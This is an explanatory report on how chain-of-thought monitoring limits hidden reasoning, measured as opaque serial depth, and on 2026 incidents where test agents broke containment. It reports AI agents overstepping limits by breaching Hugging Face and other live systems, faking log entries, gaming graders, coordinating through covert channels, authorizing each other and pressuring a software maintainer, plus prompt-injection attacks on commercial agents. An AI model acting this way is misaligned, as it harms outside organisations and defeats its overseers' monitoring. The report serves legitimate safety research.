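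Korbak and colleagues call this the externalized reasoning property, and it has two parts. For sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and people can normally understand what it contains. The need to write reasoning down follows from the architecture, but its readability depends on training. Models first learn to predict human writing, so they tend to use words with their usual meanings, but the architecture doesn't prevent them from using a private code.

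Models also write down reasoning that they could have done internally. Korbak and colleagues give the example "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor could catch a prompt injection from such a sentence, and a model misled by the injection has no reason to leave it out. A model with its own aim might leave out reasoning that reveals the aim, especially if it learns that someone reads its reasoning. A monitor can rely only on the reasoning that such a model has to write down.

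### Counting the hidden steps

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a way to measure how much a model can work out before it has to write. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a readable step. They measure that length with circuit depth, a measure from the theory of computation. Counting layers would be simpler, but engineers disagree about what counts as a layer, and some layers do more work in sequence than others.

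A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations called gates. Here, a gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. Gates that don't need each other's results can run at the same time. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on its longest path, which is also how many steps the calculation would take with unlimited parallel processors.

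Many circuits can compute the same function *f*, so the depth of a network with *S* parameters is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size:

Depth(*f*) = min (longest path in *C*), over all circuits *C* that compute *f* with size polynomial in *S*

Without the size limit, a giant table listing the output for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit.

To find a language model's opaque serial depth, an analyst treats everything it does in response to a prompt as one large circuit and marks some points in it as readable, usually the tokens. For each readable point *u*, let *f*<sub>*u*</sub> be the function that computes it from the readable points that feed into it. Then

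opaque serial depth = max Depth(*f*<sub>*u*</sub>), over all readable points *u*

For a transformer that writes readable text, this is the depth of a single forward pass, because each new token ends the hidden path.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through an example network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. The hidden neurons then apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

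| Stage | Multiply | Add four numbers | Apply ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

The first hidden layer needs no addition because there is only one input. Adding four numbers takes two steps, since the circuit can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. Adding 4,096 numbers this way takes twelve steps, so widening a network lengthens the hidden path much less than adding layers does.

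The researchers did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. For the smallest, with about 1 billion parameters, the depth with *T* tokens of text is at most

4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*

At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, log₂ *T* is 15 and the total depth is 4,490. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, has a total depth of 11,662. It has 27 times as many parameters but is only 2.6 times as deep.

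These figures are upper bounds because finding the shallowest circuit that computes the function is generally impractical. The depth of any circuit that computes it is an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that takes seconds to calculate a bound from a model's code. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the ones they worked out by hand.

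Theory gives some reason to expect planning to need depth. If some widely believed conjectures are true, low-depth circuits can't solve certain problems that an ordinary step-by-step program solves in reasonable time. One of these is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choices with uncertain results. These results describe how the required depth grows with the size of the problem, so they don't show that any particular harmful plan requires a path longer than 4,490 gates.

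### Designs that lengthen the hidden path

The argument applies to transformers that reason in text, but other designs can do more computation between readable steps. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *T* is the number of tokens, *D* is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, and *T*<sub>cot</sub> is the number of hidden reasoning steps. O(…) describes how depth grows, ignoring constant factors.

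| Design | Hidden path | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | Up through the layers once for each token | O(*L*(log *T* + log *D*)) |
| Recurrent network | Up through the layers, and from each token to the next | O((*L* + *T*) log *D*) |
| Transformer that reasons in continuous hidden states | Through all the layers again at every reasoning step | O(*L* *T*<sub>cot</sub>(log *T* + log *D*)) |
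| Any of these with unreadable memory | Through everything that contributed to the memory | No bound in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |

A recurrent network passes a hidden state from one token to the next, so its depth can grow in proportion to the length of the text. For 32,768 tokens, the formula for its depth contains the number 32,768, while the transformer's contains only the logarithm, 15. The difference is smaller for some recurrent designs. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that a much shallower circuit can do the same calculation as Mamba, a well-known recurrent model, so Mamba's depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's.

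A model that reasons in continuous hidden states does not write its reasoning down. Meta's experimental COCONUT feeds the output of its last layer straight back into its first layer instead of choosing a word. After a thousand steps, the hidden path is a thousand times as long as a single forward pass. A looped transformer, which runs through the same layers several times before writing each token, is less extreme. Looping twice through 60 layers gives about the same depth as going once through 120, but a developer could add many more loops.

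If an agent keeps notes between sessions in ordinary text, the notes don't increase the depth of its unreadable reasoning, since each note is a readable step. If it stores hidden states instead, each session can continue the unreadable work of the previous one, and the model's size no longer limits how long that work can continue. The same problem arises when several agents exchange hidden states instead of messages.

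### Choosing what counts as readable

All these figures depend on which steps the analyst marks as readable. When an agent writes its plan as a program, the harness runs the program exactly as written. The chain of thought has no such fixed meaning, because only the model uses it, and its words may not do what they appear to do.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a step is readable. An analyst can test whether people or other models can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that step alone. The analyst can also examine how training shaped the step, since text that a model learned by imitating people is more likely to have its ordinary meaning. They concede that both methods leave a lot to judgement.

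*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a test that takes less work to run, in which a language model rates the reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning that the answer should need). Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a useful basic check but too weak to certify a step as readable.

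Sheffield and colleagues replace part of this judgement with a rule about how developers built the model. Under their rule, a step is readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model originally learned to produce human-understandable output at that step.
- Developers haven't added new kinds of output, such as invented symbols or hidden states.
- Developers haven't changed the model so that it treats the output as a different kind of data.

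Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting measure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A company can calculate it before training starts, when the design is still easy to change, but it doesn't rise if ordinary training later turns the reasoning into gibberish. They accept this limitation and present NLS depth as a complement to direct tests of the text.

Their circuits also use more powerful gates, which can apply any function to two 32-bit numbers and produce a third. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

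*L*(4⌈log₂ *D*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *T*⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 26 layers and represents each token with 1,152 numbers, so the estimate is 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. A more careful count gives 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound of 4,490 for the same model. Depths are therefore comparable only if the analysts count in the same way.

The measured depth can also be misleadingly high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, repeats a small balancing calculation many times in every layer, which adds 12,200 to its depth. Each calculation handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it can't hold a secret plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

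Even so, NLS depth distinguishes ordinary growth from a change of design. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. If current trends in computing power and model design continue, depth would double only every three or four years. Switching to reasoning in hidden states could multiply it by hundreds or thousands at once.

DiffusionGemma, an open model that Google DeepMind released in 2026, shows how much a model's depth depends on which steps count as readable. It fills a block of text with random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes along the current tokens and vectors (lists of numbers) that reflect the probabilities of alternative tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports a depth of 608,016 if nobody can read these intermediate states. That is 28.6 times the depth of the corresponding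 Gemma 4 model, which writes one token at a time. If the states are readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

To find out which figure was fairer, the researchers limited the vectors to information about the few most likely tokens at each position. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so it didn't seem to need the rest of the information. More than 85% of the tokens that the model gave a probability above 3% matched the final word at that position or a nearby one, or had a similar meaning. On a set of monitoring tests, DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4.

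The lower figure therefore looks reasonable for this model, but someone who reads only the finished text can miss a step. In one experiment, the researchers asked for a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it, so a digit the calculation needed didn't appear in the answer. Engels and colleagues also warn that different training could make the hidden states of a similar model much harder to read.

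### How much models plan without writing

A depth of several thousand gates is a poor guide to how long a plan a model can make in one forward pass. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested this in *The Depth Ceiling* with a puzzle that resembles a railway map. Several lines of equal length leave a central station, and the model has to name the first stop on the line that ends at a given terminus. Nothing near the centre reveals the answer, so the model has to trace the line back from its end. The number of stops on the line sets the number of planning steps.

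The researchers trained or prompted models to answer without writing any reasoning. They credited a model with a given number of steps if it did detectably better than guessing, even by a small margin.

| Model and conditions | Most steps |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained only on the puzzle | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, trained on puzzles of that length | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, shown a few examples | 7 |
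| Best trained models, on longer puzzles than they trained on | 8 |
| Models trained to write out the steps | 20, the most tried |

Models that wrote out their reasoning learned the twenty-step puzzles after only 20 training updates, so the puzzles are easy for a model that can write. The ability to solve them without writing improved only slowly as models got larger.

Models may struggle more to discover a method than to carry it out. Models trained directly on puzzles of six, seven or eight steps never got beyond guessing, yet some trained on shorter puzzles could solve eight-step ones. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to plan at least fifteen steps silently after training on a mix of easy and hard problems. Ordinary training data has a similar mix, so a model might learn longer silent plans than these experiments suggest.

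They expected the limit to persist in the strongest models, but the newest they tested was GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that the set of tasks the model can do without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded". Davies and Bearman (2026) quote this in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* as evidence that written reasoning is becoming less informative. This doesn't show how GPT-6 Astra would do on the railway puzzle, but it makes the seven-step result a poor guide to current models.

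Developers who rely on reading the chain of thought therefore need to repeat such tests for each new model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that a safety case based on written reasoning would also have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning.

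### Training a model to think less between words

Developers could try to reduce hidden reasoning as well as measure it. A forward pass uses the same number of layers for easy and hard tokens, and models can use the spare layers on easy tokens to prepare for later text. In *A Transformer Architecture Alteration to Incentivise Externalised Reasoning*, Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026) propose removing that spare capacity.

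They add a small component at every fifth layer that estimates whether the model can stop there. If it stops, the remaining layers add nothing, and the model chooses its token from the result so far. In the first stage of training, the altered model learns to imitate the original while stopping where the original's later layers would barely have changed its prediction. In the second stage, it learns by trial and error to maximise a reward:

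*R* = *R*<sub>task</sub> − λ × (average exit layer) − β × *D*<sub>KL</sub>

*R*<sub>task</sub> rewards correct answers, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the model's choice of words has moved from the original model's. A developer can increase λ to strengthen the incentive to stop early, but this may reduce accuracy.

The effect so far is small. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average share of layers in use fell from 98% to about 95% over the second stage, and to 90% in some runs. Accuracy on questions about what characters in a story believe rose from 47% to between 55% and 60%. Pavlova and colleagues tested each version on only 60 questions and left studying the effect on monitoring for later work.

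The method also lowers the average depth but not the maximum. The altered model can still use every layer on a difficult token, so its opaque serial depth doesn't fall. A strict limit would require removing layers or forcing the model to stop, and either would probably make it less capable.

### Short plans and hidden motives

Opaque serial depth limits how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, but a harmful decision may need very little reasoning. An agent tidying Alice's folder could delete her only backup with one command, and deciding to do so might take only a step or two of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks, such as long-running sabotage that avoids detection, require extended reasoning. They leave open whether this is true of the most serious harms in general, and expect more exceptions as people trust AI with higher-stakes work.

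Even a long harmful plan can leave text that looks innocent. An agent trying to weaken a security program has to work out how the program behaves, which may take pages of reasoning, but an honest agent repairing the program would write much the same pages. The motive and the final choice of what to change might fit within a single forward pass and never be written down, so a monitor could read most of the reasoning and still miss the part that makes it harmful.

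Training affects whether models write down harmful intentions. Developers usually teach reasoning by rewarding correct final answers, without grading the reasoning text. According to Korbak and colleagues, the text can therefore contain intentions that training would penalise in an answer. If developers also grade the reasoning, for example by penalising offensive passages, the model may learn to omit those passages without changing what it does.

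The pressure can also be indirect. A model uses many of the same parameters to write its reasoning and its answers, so training the answers to look good can make the reasoning look good too. Developers may also read the reasoning to find and fix loopholes in their training tasks, and over many rounds this can favour models that exploit loopholes without mentioning them. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out all training on the reasoning, because it might also teach models to think in safer ways. How to weigh that possible benefit against the loss of information is unresolved.

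Heavy training for correct answers can also make the reasoning text harder to follow. An OpenAI report on misbehaving agents included plain-language interpretations beside extracts from the agents' reasoning. Davies and Bearman infer that OpenAI thought readers wouldn't understand the extracts alone.

In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade them. OpenAI found no sign of steganography (hiding a message inside one that looks ordinary) and concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. In OpenAI's evaluations, the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

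The lack of visible steganography fits the depth argument, but it is weak evidence because good steganography is hard to notice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a transformer could in theory hide reasoning in text undetectably, and they expect that deliberate training could eventually teach it to do so.

### What developers could disclose

People outside a company often can't tell whether a new model has a longer hidden path, because they see neither its design nor its raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five indicators with each major model, one for each condition that monitoring depends on.

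| Condition | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| The model has to write out complex reasoning | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders |
| People can read the text | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| The text reflects the model's actual reasoning | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that it misses |
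| Reading the text helps | How much better the monitor does than one that sees only actions |

The third condition needs several tests because the text can misrepresent the reasoning in different ways. To check whether a model makes up a justification after settling on an answer, testers can plant a hint in the question and see whether the written reasoning mentions using it. If the words are filler that gives the model more time to calculate, altering them may not change the answer. If the model hides a code in its choice of words, rewording the text should worsen its performance.

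Davies and Bearman compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. No company reported all five indicators, but at least one company had reported each of them, so the proposal is practical. But the companies use different tests, which makes their models hard to compare. Most of the results also come from private evaluations that outsiders can't repeat.

Companies have reasons to withhold raw reasoning. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Anthropic has said that sharing details of an architecture carries a high risk of accidental leaks. Davies and Bearman therefore limit this access to governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies or under agreed terms. Several developers have already shared raw reasoning with the evaluation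 group METR in this way.

A single depth figure would reveal less. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a company with a secret design report its model's NLS depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculating both the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a rough figure of this kind after press reports that GPT-6 Astra might be a looped transformer. He said the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

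That rules out a long chain of hidden reasoning steps, but GPT-4's design is also secret, so outsiders can't derive a number from the statement. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's best earlier models, since those may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower. They say it is unclear why Astra is less monitorable, but that greater depth could be a significant part of the cause.

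Disclosure may also not be enough to change what companies release. OpenAI itself reported the decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, drew considerable criticism for it, and released the model anyway.

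## Where chokepoints have failed

The publicly recorded failures are of two kinds. In the first, outsiders attacked commercial agents by controlling text that the agents read. In the second, agents under test in 2026 acted against real people and organisations on the internet without direction from any outsider.

### Eleven attacks on commercial agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agents Cursor and Devin. In its analysis, every attack violated at least two of five security principles. These are least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance, secure information flow and "human weak link", which requires designers to allow for human error, such as a user approving a prompt without understanding it.

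| Principle | Attacks | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | All |
| Least privilege | 6 | Copilot data theft, Devin exposed ports, Devin secret leaks, Cursor AgentFlayer, Claude Code data theft, AI ClickFix |
| Complete mediation | 3 | Copilot data theft, DeepSeek account takeover, Terminal DiLLMa |
| Tamper resistance | 2 | ChatGPT memory (SpAIware), Amp command execution |
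| Human weak link | 2 | ChatGPT Operator, AI ClickFix |

In the SpAIware case, an attacker used a web page or document to plant instructions in the memory that ChatGPT's Mac app used to store a user's preferences. The app treated this memory as trusted, so it kept sending the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. The paper's discussion of this case also cites excessive privilege as a cause, because the app could contact any server at any time. Counting this case would raise the total for least privilege to seven.

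The paper concludes that separating instructions from data, generating least-privilege policies that software can verify, and tracking information flow would stop a large share of such attacks, but all three still depend on unsolved research problems. The researchers chose the cases as representative examples rather than sampling them, so the counts don't show how common each failure is. A collection with more unwanted payments or deletions might have given different totals. All eleven cases also involve an outside attacker, so they are evidence only about models that have been misled.

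### Tests that reached the real internet

The 2026 incidents happened while organisations were testing how well models could attack computer systems. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The table draws on statements by OpenAI, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The source for the changes at Anthropic is eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

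| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed boundary | Agents could fetch software packages but not reach the internet or one another | The test environment had no internet connection | Agents would use the open internet only to download tools |
| Why it didn't hold | Agents exploited unknown flaws in the package service | A misconfiguration left a connection open | Nothing enforced the limit |
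| Who it affected | Hugging Face, customers of two other services, and OpenAI itself | Three organisations | Maintainers of an open-source project and other GitHub users |
| How staff noticed | A security alert, six days after the main breach | A review of old test records | A security alert about unusual traffic |
| Main changes | Removed the package service from the test environment, strengthened isolation, extended monitoring of written reasoning | Paused tests, then resumed them with more controls, including real-time detection | Began tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring |

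OpenAI had several earlier warnings. According to the company's technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the same kind of test but decided not to stop the test. When the package service failed on 4 July, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known routes and rebuilt the service. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had regained internet access.

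Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents.

Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to produce the required answers, but wrongly believed the program that scored the test would also check how they had obtained them. They were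 therefore looking for a way to fool the program, and believed Hugging Face might hold clues to how it worked.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, the earliest in April. The test environment belonged to Irregular, a company that builds security tests, and Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. In the most serious case, Claude took credentials and reached several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had contacted by the end of July had noticed anything. Anthropic later put the number of incidents at four, and a wider scan found no others as severe.

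An OpenAI model also broke into a real website during an Irregular test, because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target. OpenAI (2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration too.

AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs (8.2%). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity, so the 19 are not independent events. AISI emphasises that no agent escaped its sandbox, since the testers had opened the internet connection on purpose. AISI discovered the activity three days after it began, contained it within about an hour, and has found no resulting harm.

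### Six ways the boundary gave way

Monitors can miss a channel because nobody thinks of it as one. The package service gave OpenAI's agents a storage channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973. The rebuild in July erased the agents' messages, but the agents soon found another part of the service to write in.

In AISI's case, the agents had internet access so that they could download tools, but one used it to research the maintainers of a public software project, invent several identities and pressure a maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. Much of this happened on GitHub, which many coding agents need for ordinary work, so a list of approved sites might not have prevented it.

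Steps that would each be acceptable on their own can also add up to harm. In one of Anthropic's cases, Mythos 5 opened an email account, registered with a public software registry and published a package, all routine steps for a developer, but the package was malicious. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it, including a security company's malware scanner. The model then used credentials from the scanner to get further into the company's systems. To stop this before publication, a monitor would have had to connect the steps or examine the package's contents.

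A monitor's records are useful only if the agent can't change them. To hide how they had obtained their answers, some of OpenAI's agents found a way to make their records show a different command from the one they had run. METR found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof therefore has to cover the log as well as the component that makes decisions.

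When one agent passes work to another, checking each agent separately can miss the plan they share. One OpenAI agent stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it reasoned that this was outside its task. Within six minutes, a second agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, and the first treated this as authorization. The agents don't have to run at the same time or come from the same company. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

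In the remaining kind of failure, the agent misleads the decider. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that one of Anthropic's monitors flagged 1% of actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. Claude Code's judging model doesn't receive the agent's explanations, partly so that they can't mislead it. OpenAI, however, found that monitors that read the agents' reasoning worked very well on records of its own incident. This may be because some of OpenAI's agents wrote that they were acting without permission, whereas Claude often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation. A monitor that accepted Claude's reasoning would have no reason to flag its actions.

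### The European Commission's response

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient. It asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

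Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could follow in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such failures. If it doesn't, the tests with the fewest safeguards on the model could also have the least outside supervision.

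### Bad configuration or capable agents

Some security specialists see the incidents as ordinary engineering mistakes that a correctly built boundary would have prevented. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, describes the OpenAI breach as mainly a failure of containment and argues that long-established security practice still determines how such cases turn out.

The Irregular incidents are the best evidence for this view. Models from two companies got out through connections that should not have existed, and checking every route to the internet beforehand would probably have revealed them. AISI had no technical barrier to out-of-scope internet use, although it already used finer network controls in its other tests. None of its agents tried to break out of their virtual machines, so this is only weak evidence that the machines would have contained them.

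Even at OpenAI, existing safeguards might have limited the damage. The company didn't run its monitors of written reasoning on these tests, but it estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI used its investigation to improve how well its monitors catch this kind of behaviour. OpenAI also found that the harness and instructions it uses in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. But this result measures how often a model tries to get out and doesn't show whether a boundary would stop it.

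The opposing view is that capable agents will keep finding gaps in any boundary large enough to be useful. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the incident, but in June and July agents exploited at least three previously unknown flaws in the package service, one of which gave them internet access. A review of the settings would not have revealed flaws that the service's own developer didn't know about. Agents also got out again quickly after the July repairs, which supports this view, as does an earlier test. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview escaped a restricted environment after Anthropic told it to try.

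The number of agents matters as well. If each of *n* agents independently has a probability *p* of finding a gap, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1,200 agents each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, and agents running the same model probably search in similar ways, which would lower the 70%. But OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries, so one success could help hundreds of others.

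OpenAI's incident doesn't settle the dispute. Although the flaws were unknown, containment depended on a service too large for the complete analysis Anderson requires. A boundary that met this requirement might have held, but none of the disclosures describes agents attacking one. Many useful agents need package services, web access and a shell, which make it hard to keep the boundary small.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives a reason to keep improving boundaries. If enforcement works correctly, narrowing what a policy permits never reopens anything it already blocked, so repairs can accumulate. The argument doesn't cover flaws in the enforcement itself, which is where OpenAI's agents got through.

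Configuration also explains how the agents were able to act, but not why they went ahead. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the instructions had told Claude that everything it could reach was simulated. But the three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's system and continued. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

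Anthropic later revised its diagnosis. eSecurity Planet quotes the company as blaming "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues", which were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. AISI's evidence is similarly mixed. Faulty instructions led some of its agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but others broke the rules even though they had what they needed to solve it properly.

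Better records would help to resolve the dispute. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, leaving test environments or faking results. These cases suggest a recurring problem, but they can't show how often boundaries fail, because some involve no escape and the list doesn't include attempts that a boundary stopped. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst ones.
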